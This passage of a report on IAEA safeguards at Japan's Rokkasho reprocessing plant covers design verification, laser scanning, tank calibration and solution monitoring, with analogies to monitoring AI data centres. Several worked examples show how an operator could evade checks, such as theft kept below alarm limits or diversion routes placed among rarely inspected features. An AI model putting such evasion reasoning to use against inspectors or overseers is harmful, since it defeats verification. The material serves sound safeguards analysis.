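In 1991, before the forum had finished, the IAEA set up the JNFL Project Office within its own safeguards department. The office had to design a safeguards system for Rokkasho and have it ready as the plant was built and commissioned, at a cost that the IAEA, Japan, JNFL and supporting governments could afford.

Its staff spent the early years choosing measurement and monitoring systems and organising verification of the plant's design. Later they refined the procedures and developed software to collect and evaluate inspection data. In its final stage the team had about 35 members, including staff from several parts of the safeguards department and from the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, as well as consultants, contractors and interns. The five countries that had taken part in LASCAR also sent "cost-free experts", specialists the agency does not have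 to pay for.

JNFL supplied one of these experts to work with the team in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson say this greatly helped clear and timely communication between Vienna and Japan. It also put someone from the inspected company in the group planning the inspections. This was not necessarily harmful, but it made it more important to withhold some details, such as how inspectors would check for tampering, from people who did not need them.

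The forum had given the project office a set of techniques, which the office still had to turn into a specification for particular tanks, doors and pipes. This was slow, even though JNFL provided preliminary design information very early, because the IAEA could not yet say what it required and was not clear about its own approach. By then, JNFL's contracts also made the design very difficult to change. Before construction began, the parties shared an outline of the safeguards system but had not settled a detailed design.

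*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), written by JNFL and the American branch of the French nuclear company Orano, gives a more favourable account. According to the paper, the parties started in 1988 with no model to follow and used LASCAR's findings to establish the safeguards. JNFL looked for ways to build inspection requirements into the process, partly to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining equipment. The paper describes this as an early case of what specialists now call safeguards by design. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since JNFL could adapt its instruments to the inspectors' needs even where it could no longer move walls or tanks.

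Inspectors began applying safeguards to the reprocessing plant on 31 March 2006, almost 14 years after the forum ended. Five people had led the project by then. Ehinger and Johnson warn that the IAEA's staff changes continually, which makes it hard to maintain a relationship with an operator over the life of a project. Agreements and the reasons for them have to outlast several changes of staff, and much of the knowledge involved is confidential.

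### Checking that operations are as declared

To pursue the goal of "Operations as Declared", the project office drew up a programme of checks to supplement the main accounting measurements. Its staff identified places throughout the plant where inspectors could look for signs that JNFL was not running the process as declared. At some of these places, the IAEA uses cameras or monitors the process. At others, inspectors take random samples, arrive at short notice or record operating data. JNFL must give inspectors quick access to selected operating records.

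An operator can prepare for a check it expects, but if it cannot predict the next one, it has to keep every false record and altered flow consistent all the time. Suppose inspectors check one transfer in ten at random and always recognise a false one. Someone who needs a single false transfer has a 90% chance of escaping detection, while someone who needs 20 has only about a 12% chance. Random checks are therefore most useful against slow diversion, which frequent accounting detects poorly.

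The weak assumption in this example is that inspectors always recognise a false transfer. A careful operator would make it look like an ordinary one, and there is no published figure for how often inspectors would recognise it then. They can improve their chances by comparing several kinds of evidence, including the chemistry of the waste streams, for which JNFL declares the expected americium, curium and neptunium.

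Ehinger and Johnson call the plant's inflexible sampling system a definite handicap for random checks at short notice. Although the safeguards system was designed to need fewer inspectors, they conclude that the most valuable resource at Rokkasho was knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors who were present in the plant and noticed things.

Lyman is suspicious of the trend towards measures like these. He argues that specialists stopped treating the numerical detection goals as standards once they realised they could not meet them. The programme at Rokkasho partly fits that description, since it has no numerical target of its own. But the IAEA would have needed some of these measures even if its measurements had been ten times better, because undeclared fuel never enters the accounts.

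### The cost and who paid

Nobody appears to have published a total cost for the safeguards system. Ehinger and Johnson call it expensive but give no figure. This may be partly because the costs were split among many parties. The Japanese government paid for much of the LASCAR forum. The IAEA, the government and JNFL then shared the funding of the project, while other countries developed or supplied a good deal of equipment through their support programmes for the agency. A full total would have to include instruments, buildings, salaries and design work from the accounts of several governments and a private company.

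Building the Rokkasho plant will cost 3.7 trillion yen, or about $25 billion, according to an estimate by the Japanese body that manages the work, cited in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). With 40 years of operation and decommissioning, the total reaches 15.6 trillion yen. If safeguards cost just 1% of construction, that would be 37 billion yen, about twelve times the yearly budget of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center in 2018. The percentage is only an illustration, but an amount that hardly matters to the plant's builder can be far more than its inspectors can afford. This helps to explain why Ehinger and Johnson want the operator to carry the largest share of the cost.

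Ehinger and Johnson write that some measures cost more and were more technically demanding than the forum's members had anticipated. They say the money and effort went into more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras, and an on-site laboratory that was expensive to build and is expensive to run. For each system, someone had to write the requirements, install the equipment and test it.

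Some of these problems arose because the parties were too slow to act on the forum's sound advice. Its members had said that operator instruments must have proper authentication, yet most of the systems at Rokkasho had little or none when they were first installed, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The forum had also recommended computerised data collection, but work on the inspectors' software started much too late. JNFL then had to make costly changes to the format of its declarations and the way it transmitted them. The forum's own mistake was to expect sharing instruments to be a cheap way to save space and equipment.

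### How the operators influenced the advice

Operators knew things the IAEA needed to learn, such as where an instrument would fit and which measurements they already made. A forum on monitoring AI data centers would need the companies' engineers for the same reason. The operators' presence at LASCAR did not guarantee practical advice, however. Sharing instruments must have appealed to them because it saved space in the plant and avoided duplicate equipment, but it became one of the most difficult parts of the project.

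There is some reason to suspect that the forum was lenient, because it met in private, Japan paid for much of it, and most of its members had an interest in seeing large reprocessing plants go ahead. Kurihara worked for PNC, which ran the plants at Tokai. Ehinger and Johnson also note that Japan's national authority actively influenced every aspect of the safeguards approach at Rokkasho, though they do not accuse it of weakening anything.

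The recommendations do not look lenient, because independent surveillance, a laboratory for the inspectors inside the plant and access to the operator's accounting system all cost an operator money, reduce its privacy, or both. But BNFL and the French company COGEMA could accept such ideas more easily than JNFL, because their governments did not have to accept full IAEA safeguards. According to Hansard's *Nuclear reprocessing plant*, a British minister also said that the forum dealt only with future plants and had not discussed the existing arrangements at Sellafield.

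Five years after the forum ended, staff of BNFL, COGEMA, JNFL and PNC defended the results in *Safeguarding of large scale reprocessing and MOX plants* (1997). The IAEA had just approved the last part of a programme that gave its inspectors broader access to information and places. The companies replied that these principles already applied "in a pragmatic way" at their large plants. That claim could show that operators had accepted more access than the rules then required, or it could equally have been an argument against asking them for more.

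The operators probably did little to weaken individual measures. The forum's composition seems to have had more effect on the question it tried to answer, which was how to safeguard large plants, not whether they could be safeguarded well enough. Ehinger and Johnson's list of its recommendations contains no figure for the smallest loss that the whole system should detect, and no test by which the IAEA would conclude that it could not safeguard a plant. The Office of Technology Assessment found the same gap at the agency three years later. The IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard a plant as large as Rokkasho, nor had it considered that it might be unable to.

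## Verifying the plant's design while it was being built

Every check that the IAEA planned for Rokkasho depended on knowing what was in the building. A material balance covers only the tanks and pipes that inspectors know about, and a camera on one door is little use if the room has another exit. The agency therefore carried out design information verification, checking that the operator had built the facility to its declared design and kept it that way.

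Inspectors had to do most of the design verification during construction, because the process cells became too radioactive to enter once dissolved spent fuel had run through their pipes. They could follow a pipe along a cell wall only between the day a contractor fitted it and the day JNFL closed the cell. By the time JNFL starts commercial operation, the inspectors' observations of these cells will be more than 20 years old.

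A small undeclared change could seriously weaken safeguards. For example, a branch in the pipe that feeds the input accountability tank would let someone remove solution before anybody had measured it. The leak at Thorp was in the same kind of pipe.

### From the questionnaire to the closed cell

The procedure starts with a design information questionnaire, which the operator fills in and the state sends to the IAEA. The answers give the plant's purpose, capacity and location, and describe its layout and the route nuclear material takes through it. They also cover the features and procedures the operator uses for accounting, including the boundaries of the material balance areas. The operator has to update the answers if it later changes the plant.

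IAEA staff then examine the answers and the drawings. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from the experience at Tokai that the agency needs accurate drawings of cell layouts, equipment and flow routes for every point where inspectors measure material. It also needs the operator's procedures for mixing, sampling and transferring solutions, and information about the chemical supplies and utilities that affect safeguards. Operators often regard process information as proprietary, and it remains difficult to get.

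Design information also includes some predictions. Ehinger and Johnson want the operator to declare how much plutonium it expects to lose in the hulls and how much liquid waste it expects to produce. Inspectors can then check whether the finished plant stays within those values. Without a declared value, they would struggle to tell whether a plutonium-rich batch of waste was normal.

During construction, inspectors compared the building with the drawings. They could not check every feature that mattered, so the IAEA ranked the features by their importance to safeguards. Inspectors verified all of the highest-ranked features, progressively fewer of those ranked lower, and only a small random selection of the lowest-ranked.

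The ranking has to account for where someone would hide a diversion route. Suppose such a route needs four undeclared parts, say a valve, two lengths of pipe and an opening in a wall. If inspectors check 30% of features at random and recognise anything wrong, they have a 76% chance of finding at least one of the four. If all four parts are in a class where inspectors check only 5%, the chance is 19%. If the ranking were based only on how important each feature is in normal operation, a diverter could predict which features inspectors would rarely check and build the route there.

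Contractors kept working while inspectors checked the plant, so a pipe checked in spring might be somewhere else by autumn for ordinary reasons. Johnson and Ehinger say the biggest challenge was maintaining continuity of knowledge about the checks and making sure that nobody changed anything afterwards. Inspectors traced and documented the critical pipe runs, then returned to verify a random selection of the designs inside the cells just before JNFL closed them for good.

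The late checks were valuable because they did not depend on an unbroken record of the preceding months. But they covered only a sample, and Ehinger and Johnson admit that efforts to preserve continuity sometimes failed. They do not say how many gaps there were or how serious they were. A gap may be permanent if inspectors did not see the equipment again before closure.

The IAEA commissioned software to store the design information and the results of the checks. Ehinger and Johnson consider it a significant improvement on past practice, though still in need of refinement. Good records are essential because an inspector who has a question in 2030 about a closed cell will probably have to rely on what a predecessor wrote before 2006.

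### Keeping sensitive drawings at the plant

Some design information is too sensitive to send to IAEA headquarters in Vienna because it may contain a supplier's commercial secrets or details that would help another country build a reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson advise the parties to keep such material to a minimum. When the IAEA needs it, they recommend storing it in a controlled area at the plant, under both an IAEA seal and a state seal.

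With two seals, neither side can open the store without the other finding out. Inspectors can return years later and know they are looking at the same drawing as before, and the state can be confident that nobody has copied it in the meantime. This is inconvenient for the IAEA, because its specialists have to travel to Aomori to consult the document. An AI company that refused to send its data center plans abroad might accept a similar arrangement.

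Inspectors can also verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching tests or checking the equipment around it. If the inside of a machine is secret, for instance, they can trace every pipe that enters or leaves it and see during a test whether as much liquid comes out as went in. Matching amounts would show that the machine had no unexplained outlet, at least under test conditions, without revealing how it works.

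### Calibrating the tanks

Even a tank that matches its drawing exactly is useless for accounting until someone has established how its instruments relate to its contents. Rokkasho's tanks have dip tubes, through which air flows slowly down into the liquid and bubbles out at the open end. The pressure needed to push the bubbles out depends on the depth of liquid above the end of the tube:

P = ρ · g · h

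Here P is the pressure in excess of the air pressure at the top of the tank, ρ is the density of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. A second tube that ends a known distance higher up gives the density, because the difference between the two pressures depends only on the density and that distance. The method suits a radioactive cell because the pressure gauge can be outside. The gauge must be very precise, because three metres of water produce a pressure of about 29,400 pascals and a one-centimetre change in depth changes that by only 98 pascals.

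Inspectors still have to convert depth into volume, so the operator has to calibrate each tank by experiment. Multiplying the depth by the area of the base would give the wrong volume, because real tanks have curved bottoms and contain tubes and other structures that take up space. Guidance from the international standards body, ISO (2007), covers this calibration for nuclear process tanks with bubbling tubes.

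Staff fill a smaller vessel, called a prover, whose volume they know accurately. They empty it into the tank, record the pressure and temperature once the liquid has settled, and repeat until the tank is full. If each addition is 500 litres, the level might rise by 10 cm in most of the tank but by 11 cm where internal structures take up room. Staff then fit an equation to the measurements that gives the volume for any level. They repeat the whole run to see how closely the results agree.

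A wrong calibration puts the same error into the measurement of every later batch. An operator who wanted to hide a diversion would find it easier to distort one calibration than to falsify hundreds of readings. The IAEA therefore had good reason to watch the calibrations itself.

It could not watch all of them. JNFL's control system was to monitor hundreds of vessels, and JNFL had to calibrate them. After reviewing the design information, the IAEA concluded that slightly fewer than 100 were relevant to safeguards, and divided these into three groups:

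| Importance of the vessel | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| Lower | Used JNFL's calibration data to calculate its own equation |
| Higher | Watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently |
| Highest | Fully inspected three runs |

The lowest level of inspector involvement protects against a mistake or a trick in JNFL's calculations, but not against false data. If inspectors watch one run, they can compare it with the operator's other runs. If they watch three, they can judge for themselves how repeatable the measurement is.

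Ehinger and Johnson describe the work as cumbersome, slow and labor-intensive. In many cases, workers set up the calibration equipment inside the cell and added liquid directly to the tank, which nobody can do now. Staff will have to add the liquid for future checks from accessible corridors, through lines they may not have used the first time. If the new curve differs from the old one, inspectors will have to work out whether the tank has changed or the new way of filling it caused the difference.

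Permanent calibration equipment, used from the first run, would have avoided much of this difficulty. Ehinger and Johnson recommend it for future plants. They also list calibration systems that last for the life of the plant among the lessons from Tokai, so at least part of the problem at Rokkasho had come up before.

### The flaw in the input accountability tank

Before installing the input accountability tank, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how the tank worked and how well it could measure.

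The designers put sheaths around the dip tubes to keep them stable while the liquid was mixed. When JNFL later commissioned the plant without spent fuel, air bubbling from the tubes collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. At the IAEA's request, JNFL had the sheaths cut away, which took a lot of time and money.

Ehinger and Johnson do not give the size of the error, but even a small one would have mattered. If trapped air made a 3-metre depth in a straight-sided tank read 1 cm too low, the calculated volume would be about 0.3% too low. At full capacity, that is about 27 kg of plutonium a year, or more than three significant quantities. Calibration would largely have corrected for a constant offset, but it could not have corrected for one that changed as air built up and escaped.

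The tests on the copy did not prevent this, which is puzzling. Either the copy lacked the sheaths and so was not exact in the way that mattered, or it had them and nobody noticed their effect. Neither of the two accounts by Ehinger and Johnson shows which is true, or whether the sheaths were in the drawings that the IAEA had examined. If they were, the agency's own staff missed the problem too.

The episode also shows a limit of design verification. An inspector who compared the finished tank with a drawing that included the sheaths would have found no discrepancy, because JNFL had built what the designers intended. Only a test with liquid in the tank and air in the tubes could show that the design produced poor measurements. Luckily, workers could still reach the sheaths when the flaw came to light. If it had come to light after JNFL started dissolving spent fuel, the parties might have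 had to choose between a difficult remote repair and years of doubtful readings.

Johnson and Ehinger still strongly recommend building full-scale copies, but want the IAEA and the state authorities to take an active part in verifying the test results. That seems right, because an operator testing a tank mainly wants to know whether it will work in the process, while an inspector has more reason to worry about an error of a few tenths of a percent.

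### What a comparison of two laser scans can show

Visually comparing a cell full of pipes with a drawing is slow, and small changes are easy to overlook. The IAEA's project office for Rokkasho asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, to develop a better tool, which became the 3D laser range finder. The centre had a first prototype in 2002 and kept adapting the system to the agency's needs.

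*Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, by Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, explains how inspectors use laser scanning to verify a design. A scanner records the positions of the surfaces around it, and software turns the data into a three-dimensional model of the room. Objects hide whatever is behind them, so inspectors usually scan from several positions and combine the results. This first model becomes the reference, and inspectors compare it with the operator's computer model or engineering drawings. If there is no computer model, they can still measure pipe diameters and distances in the scan, including some that would be impossible to measure with traditional tools.

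For a later inspection, someone scans the room again. The software compares the new model with the reference and calculates how far each element has moved. The inspector chooses a threshold, and the software marks every larger difference in red and can log its location. The scanner can be in a different place and can even be a different type.

According to Jung and colleagues, the system can model a scene to within millimetres in a few minutes and can detect any structural change, even a minor one. The second claim is too strong, because the system will miss a thin pipe behind a large tank if the scanner never has a clear view of it, and will also miss any movement smaller than the threshold. They acknowledge that the reference model has to cover hidden areas and that inspectors must investigate whatever the software finds.

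Comparing two scans also cannot reveal an undeclared pipe that was already there during the first scan, because the pipe would appear in both models. Inspectors can find it only in the initial comparison with the drawings, so using the laser makes that check more important.

The scan shows the outside of a pipe but not what flows through it. *Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* describes an effort to combine the laser model with an image of where gamma radiation comes from, so that inspectors could see whether an undeclared pipe or duct contains nuclear material or once did. This would presumably be harder in a heavily contaminated cell, where almost everything in view gives off radiation.

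The IAEA has approved other instruments that can find things a laser misses. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into a floor or wall and records the reflections from objects inside. It can reach up to 15 metres into dry concrete or granite, but sometimes less than one metre into wet clay. Higher frequencies give a sharper picture but don't reach as deep. Infrared cameras can show warm pipes, in some cases through a wall.

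A third instrument uses X-rays to identify the metal in a pipe or vessel, though only at the surface. Jung and colleagues report a test in which a reference sample with 59% copper and 40% zinc was measured as 63.7% copper and 37.5% zinc. That is accurate enough to recognise brass, but not to confirm the exact grade of an alloy.

### Requirements that came late and cells that stay closed

Because JNFL provided design information early, the IAEA could visit the site early and plan its staffing. The information had much less effect on the building itself, because the agency had not settled its requirements and JNFL's contracts allowed few changes. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that future plants have remote viewing into the most important cells and better access for checking pipes. Both would be far easier to specify before construction begins.

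They regard the IAEA's early vagueness as "somewhat to be expected", which is fair up to a point, because the agency had never designed safeguards for such a large plant. But it did not need experience at Rokkasho to know that people would be unable to enter the cells. Even without a complete safeguards approach, it could have asked for a way to look into them again, although JNFL might well have refused because of the cost.

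Re-verifying the closed cells is possible mainly in theory. Ehinger and Johnson say inspectors could recheck some critical pipe runs where there is potential access, but only with great difficulty. In 2010, the laser range finder still needed to be modified before inspectors could take it back into the contaminated areas. The IAEA had commissioned the instrument partly to confirm that nothing had changed, but could not yet use it where this was hardest to confirm by other means.

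The method has a longer record at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors have scanned its tunnels since 2014. After each section is excavated, they scan it with precise scanners on fixed stands and add the results to a growing model. Later they return with mobile scanners, which cover the tunnels more efficiently, and look for differences from the model. This is good evidence that repeated scanning works over many years of construction. It is weaker evidence for Rokkasho's process cells, because inspectors at Onkalo can take their scanners back into the tunnels.

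Any building work at Rokkasho since the cells closed raises the same problem. JNFL has had to modify the plant under the safety rules that Japan adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the IAEA needs to verify any change that affects the declared design. In rooms that people can enter, inspectors can compare the new layout with their earlier records. A new pipe through the shielding would be harder to verify, because they could check the outer end but might not be able to see the inner end. Inside the cells, they have to rely largely on the old records and on whether the process behaves as the design predicts. For example, if a hidden branch drained solution from the pipe between two calibrated tanks, less liquid would arrive in the second tank than had left the first.

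## Monitoring solutions in tanks

A shortfall in a transfer between two tanks is useful evidence only if both tanks are measured around the time of the transfer. JNFL will move solution day and night once the plant is running, so inspectors depend on solution monitoring, which continuously records the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the process tanks. It works without an inspector in the building and covers the part of the plant where the plutonium is dissolved.

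Inspectors at Karlsruhe copied pen traces for 25 tanks. Those at Tokai had computer graphs, but Ehinger and Johnson call these graphs rudimentary and say inspectors needed experience to interpret them. Rokkasho has more than 90 monitored vessels, too many for anyone to follow by eye.

### From air pressure to litres

The main sensors are the bubbling dip tubes that staff calibrated during construction. Besides the two submerged tubes, a tank typically has a third that ends in the air space at the top. One gauge measures the pressure difference between the two submerged tubes, P₁. Another measures the difference between the deepest tube and the air space, P₂. The calculation then has three steps:

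ρ = P₁ / (g · d)

h = P₂ / (ρ · g)

V = F(h)

Here ρ is the density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the vertical distance between the ends of the two submerged tubes, h is the level and V is the volume. F is the calibration curve for that tank.

Suppose the tubes end 0.25 m apart and P₁ is 3,433 pascals. Dividing P₁ by 9.81 and by 0.25 gives a density of 1,400 kg per cubic metre. If P₂ is 27,468 pascals, the level is 2 m above the end of the deepest tube. If the calibration curve gives 10 cubic metres at that level, and the laboratory finds 2 g of plutonium per litre, the tank holds 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities. A 0.05% error in the volume would be 5 litres, containing 10 g of plutonium.

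The density measurement needs more care because P₁ is so small. An error of 2 pascals in P₁, the pressure of about 0.15 mm of this solution, changes the calculated density by 0.06% and the calculated level by the same percentage in the opposite direction. The same error in P₂ would change the level by only 0.007%.

Calculating the mass of the solution instead of its volume nearly cancels these opposite errors. In a straight-sided tank with base area A, the mass is ρ · A · h, which simplifies to A · P₂ / g, so errors in measuring the density don't affect the result.

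JAEA found mass readings useful for monitoring a tank of plutonium solution at Tokai. Radiation from the plutonium splits water and produces hydrogen, so the operator has to circulate the solution with air and can stop the air only briefly to take an accurate measurement. While the air was flowing, the volume reading fluctuated and was about 0.2% too low. The mass reading was much steadier, and JAEA could use it to see that the solution was slowly evaporating.

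### Fifteen years of experience at Tokai

*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes more than 15 years of dip-tube measurements for plutonium accounting at the conversion facility next to the Tokai reprocessing plant. The facility's input tank held about 300 litres and normally received 55 kg of plutonium at a time, so a 0.1% error in volume meant an error of 55 g in the measured amount of plutonium.

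Seemingly trivial effects can cause errors of that size. The table gives Hosoma's percentage estimates for conditions at the facility and shows what each would amount to for the 20 kg in the example above.

| Effect | Conditions at Tokai | Size | Equivalent for 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution expands | 6°C between tank and laboratory | 0.42% | 84 g |
| Air pressure falls with height | Gauge 11 m above the tank | 0.13% | 26 g |
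| The tank expands | 16°C warmer than when calibrated | 0.08% | 16 g |
| Bubbles form differently | Plutonium solution instead of water | 0.05% | 10 g |
| Air loses pressure along the tube | Slow air flow | 0.001% | 0.2 g |

The liquid's expansion matters because the laboratory reports the plutonium per litre at its own reference temperature, while the liquid in the tank may be several degrees warmer or cooler. The operator corrects for this by comparing the density in the tank with the density of the sample, which shows how much the liquid has expanded. This leaves an error of about 0.03%. The facility also corrected for the height of the gauge. It had not yet corrected for the tank's expansion or the bubbles, whose effects partly cancelled.

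Gauges also drift. In the example tank, a drift of 20 pascals in P₂ would change the calculated volume by about 7 litres, but the same drift in P₁ would change it by 58 litres, a volume that contains about 117 g of plutonium. At Tokai, automatic valves periodically disconnected the gauges from the tank and reset their zero point. Once or twice a month, staff checked the gauges against known pressures, which they produced by placing weights on a precisely made piston.

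Hosoma found that the tube ends inevitably became partly clogged, even though staff humidified the air. A partial blockage would normally make the pressure read too high, because the air needs extra pressure to get past it. To catch such faults, staff compared each day's readings with the values they expected from earlier readings, the recorded operations and the normal rate of evaporation, which was 0.1 litres or more a day.

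With this care, the facility kept the systematic error in volume below 0.1% and the random error below 0.15%, according to Hosoma. Both were at most half the international target values. The operator produced these figures and was using them to argue for stricter targets, so it had some interest in a good result. But Japanese and IAEA inspectors were present when it ran the system, and they used the system themselves until they had their own. The results also cover 124 transfers.

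Better gauges can reduce only part of the total error, because the laboratory's measurement of plutonium concentration has its own error of 0.1% to 0.2%. For the example tank, a concentration error of 0.15% is 30 g. Reducing the volume error from 0.2% to 0.05% would lower the combined error from 50 g to about 32 g. Once the volume error is well below the laboratory's, improving it further reduces the total very little.

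### Twelve important tanks and about eighty others

Giving every vessel at Rokkasho this much attention would have been very expensive. The IAEA therefore split the monitoring into two tiers.

The 12 most important vessels have independent high-accuracy pressure gauges, which IAEA staff say the agency owns. The gauges connect directly to the air lines of JNFL's dip tubes. During commissioning, this equipment achieved a volume uncertainty of 0.05%. If all of that uncertainty were systematic, it would amount to 4 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity, or half a significant quantity. The 0.05% figure is better than Tokai's, but it comes from new equipment in newly calibrated tanks. Tokai's figures reflect many years of use, so they are probably a better guide to what inspectors can expect at Rokkasho in the long run.

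The gauges are independent of JNFL, but the tubes and the air supply are not. If the air supply to a tube fails while the tank is filling, liquid can rise inside the tube and the gauge will read too low. The first-tier system therefore checks the air flow on the input and output accountability tanks, the two most critical vessels. Another gauge measures the pressure above the liquid in the plutonium evaporator.

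For about 80 other vessels, inspectors use signals from JNFL's own sensors. Most are industrial pressure gauges, but some are temperature sensors or neutron detectors on the extraction equipment. Each signal splits, and one copy goes to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building, then to their central computer. Better electronics alone cannot make this data trustworthy, because even an accurate copy comes from a sensor that JNFL controls.

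Less accurate sensors are still useful. In a tank of 10 cubic metres, a sensor with a 1% error could be wrong by 100 litres, which is too much for precise accounting. But it would clearly show if the tank had emptied while JNFL had declared it idle. Suzuki and Terao (2013) point out in *Solution Monitoring Evaluated by Proliferation Risk Assessment and Fuzzy Optimization Analysis* that dip-tube equipment is important for safety as well as for safeguards, so JNFL also has its own reasons to keep the sensors working.

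By 2014 the electronics were already due for renewal. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) describes new hardware for collecting data from the 12 high-accuracy systems and new operating software for the inspectors' cabinets. The upgrade added several levels of redundancy. It also let inspectors calibrate the gauges with a portable system, so they could check for drift without removing a gauge from the tank's air lines.

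Plenteda and colleagues, who worked for the IAEA, call the monitoring system one of the most important and complex unattended systems at Rokkasho, and they expected the upgrade to make the whole system much more robust and reliable. The computers used to monitor the pipes and tanks will not last for the life of the plant, though the pipes and tanks themselves may. JNFL plans to process its first commercial fuel in October 2027 at the earliest, when hardware from this upgrade would be at least 13 years old.

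### From readings to alarms

The inspectors' software converts the pressures and temperatures into volumes, densities and flow rates. It then looks for events, such as a tank filling, emptying or staying at the same level. This is difficult because a tank's level can change for many reasons and a pump may pause halfway through a transfer.

In *Tank Monitoring Evaluation Systems*, Howell, Binner and colleagues (2009) explain that tank monitoring software can break the record into small pieces, called sub-events, and combine them into the events that most likely explain the data. For instance, a rise, a short pause and a second rise might together be one delivery from the tank upstream. If the software treated the two rises as separate deliveries, it would fail to match them with the single batch the upstream tank had sent.

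Next, the software compares each event with a reference signature, the pattern that inspectors expect for that tank. A tank might normally fill, mix its contents for an hour, stand still for a measurement, release a sample and then empty. If it empties without standing still first, the software raises an alarm. This works only if the operator acts consistently, and Ehinger and Johnson say the operator must set standard procedures that software can check.

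Finally, the software compares how much left one tank with how much arrived in the next. Suppose the sending tank falls from 10,000 litres to 500, while the receiving tank gains 9,470 litres. The transfer is 30 litres short, and at 2 g of plutonium per litre the missing solution contains 60 g. If each gauge has an error of 5 litres when its tank is full, the comparison has an error of about 7 litres, so gauge error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

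The cause may still be innocent, because some liquid stays in the pumps and pipes during one transfer and comes out in another. Inspectors therefore need to know how much liquid was missing after earlier transfers along the same route. If those transfers were 25 litres short on average, with a standard deviation of 10 litres, a shortfall of 30 litres is normal. An alarm limit three standard deviations above the average would be 55 litres.

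Someone who knew the limit could take an extra 20 litres each time, bringing the typical shortfall to 45 litres. If the variations are normally distributed, each theft would trigger an alarm about one time in six. Collecting 8 kg of plutonium this way would take 200 thefts, and the thief would have only about an 18% chance of completing the first ten without an alarm. Inspectors who tracked the average would notice the change even sooner.

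As this example suggests, solution monitoring is probably very powerful for dilute solutions, as long as the sensor readings are genuine and the historical data include no earlier thefts. It is less reassuring after the evaporator, where 30 to 40 litres contain a significant quantity of plutonium, so four unexplained litres would contain roughly a kilogram. The tanks for concentrated solution are smaller, which reduces the error in litres, but inspectors have to set much tighter limits.

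### How much monitoring improves detection

The case for adding solution monitoring rests on weaknesses in nuclear material accounting. Frey, Bakel and colleagues, in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, point out that accounting is particularly weak at the start of the process, where the only earlier figures are the power stations' estimates. Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003), in *Solution Monitoring*, expected monitoring to be "challenging but extremely useful".

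Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already tried to quantify the benefit. *Solution monitoring* (1997) used simulated data for Rokkasho, first with three tanks and then with a more realistic 15. The study divided each tank's record into periods when the true level was constant and periods when solution was moving, and tested both kinds of period for losses of volume and mass.

The study also proposed a way to correct systematic errors. If two tanks always disagree by the same percentage, inspectors can measure the disagreement over a number of transfers and subtract it afterwards. For example, if the constant disagreement is 0.3% and each comparison has a random error of 0.2%, averaging 20 transfers reduces the random error to 0.2% divided by √20, or about 0.045%. For 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the uncorrected disagreement would be 24 kg, and the uncertainty left after correction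 would be about 3.6 kg.

As with the baseline for near-real-time accountancy, the inspectors must know that nobody removed any solution during those 20 transfers. Transfers before the first spent fuel arrived would have been the safest to use, since the tanks contained no plutonium worth stealing, but those transfers may have behaved slightly differently from later ones of hot, radioactive solution. The correction also cannot remove an error that both tanks share, because their readings would agree.

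*Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring*, a Los Alamos report, gives a similar estimate of the possible benefit. Under certain assumptions, monitoring could reduce the standard deviation of the annual material balance from about 17 kg to about 4 kg. With the usual 5% false alarm rate, the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would fall from 56 kg to 13 kg, or from seven significant quantities to fewer than two. The report warns that such a large improvement will not always be possible, but argues that monitoring would always help inspectors confirm their estimates of measurement errors. Estimating these errors had been a major problem with the accounts at Tokai.

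A later American project looked at the combined effect of accounting and monitoring. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012), in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, use a simple formula for the case where the two methods are independent:

P(combined) = 1 − (1 − P(accounts)) · (1 − P(monitoring))

If accounting has a 20% chance of detecting a particular diversion and monitoring independently has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one detects it is 60%. False alarms combine in the same way, so two independent methods that each produce a false alarm 5% of the time will together produce at least one almost 10% of the time. This calculation is wrong when both methods use the same gauge, because one false reading can then defeat both. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that shared instruments need a different calculation.

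One of the simulated diversions starts in the dissolver. The model plant processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and handles 53 kg of plutonium a day. Normally 99.9% of the fuel dissolves, and the rest leaves with the hulls. If the operator makes the acid somewhat weaker and about 1°C cooler, only 99.5% dissolves. The extra 0.4% contains about 0.2 kg of plutonium a day, so 8 kg would reach the hulls in a little over five weeks.

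The density of the dissolver solution should reveal the change, since less fuel has gone into it. But detecting a loss of 8 kg over 90 days this way would require density measurements accurate to better than 0.04%. At Tokai, tank and laboratory densities agreed to within about 0.14% (one standard deviation). Inspectors could much more easily notice that the operator had changed the acid, because its density differs by 1.7% between the two recipes. They may therefore learn more by monitoring the operating conditions than by trying to measure a small loss directly.

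The project's three diversion scenarios were difficult to detect with accounts alone but fairly easy to detect with both methods. That is encouraging, but the researchers developed the scenarios to illustrate the method and relied heavily on simulated data. They had also hoped to use old data from Barnwell, where staff had carried out test diversions, but problems with those data made them less useful than expected. This left little evidence from real diversions.

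In 2012 the project was still evaluating how often the combined system would raise false alarms, because nobody had developed a full version that accounted for the large number of statistical tests. If inspectors ran one test a day on each of 92 vessels, and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have to investigate about 340 false alarms a year. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would reduce that to about 34, but it would also lower the probability of detecting a loss of three standard deviations in a single test from 75% to 46%.

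### What level and density cannot reveal

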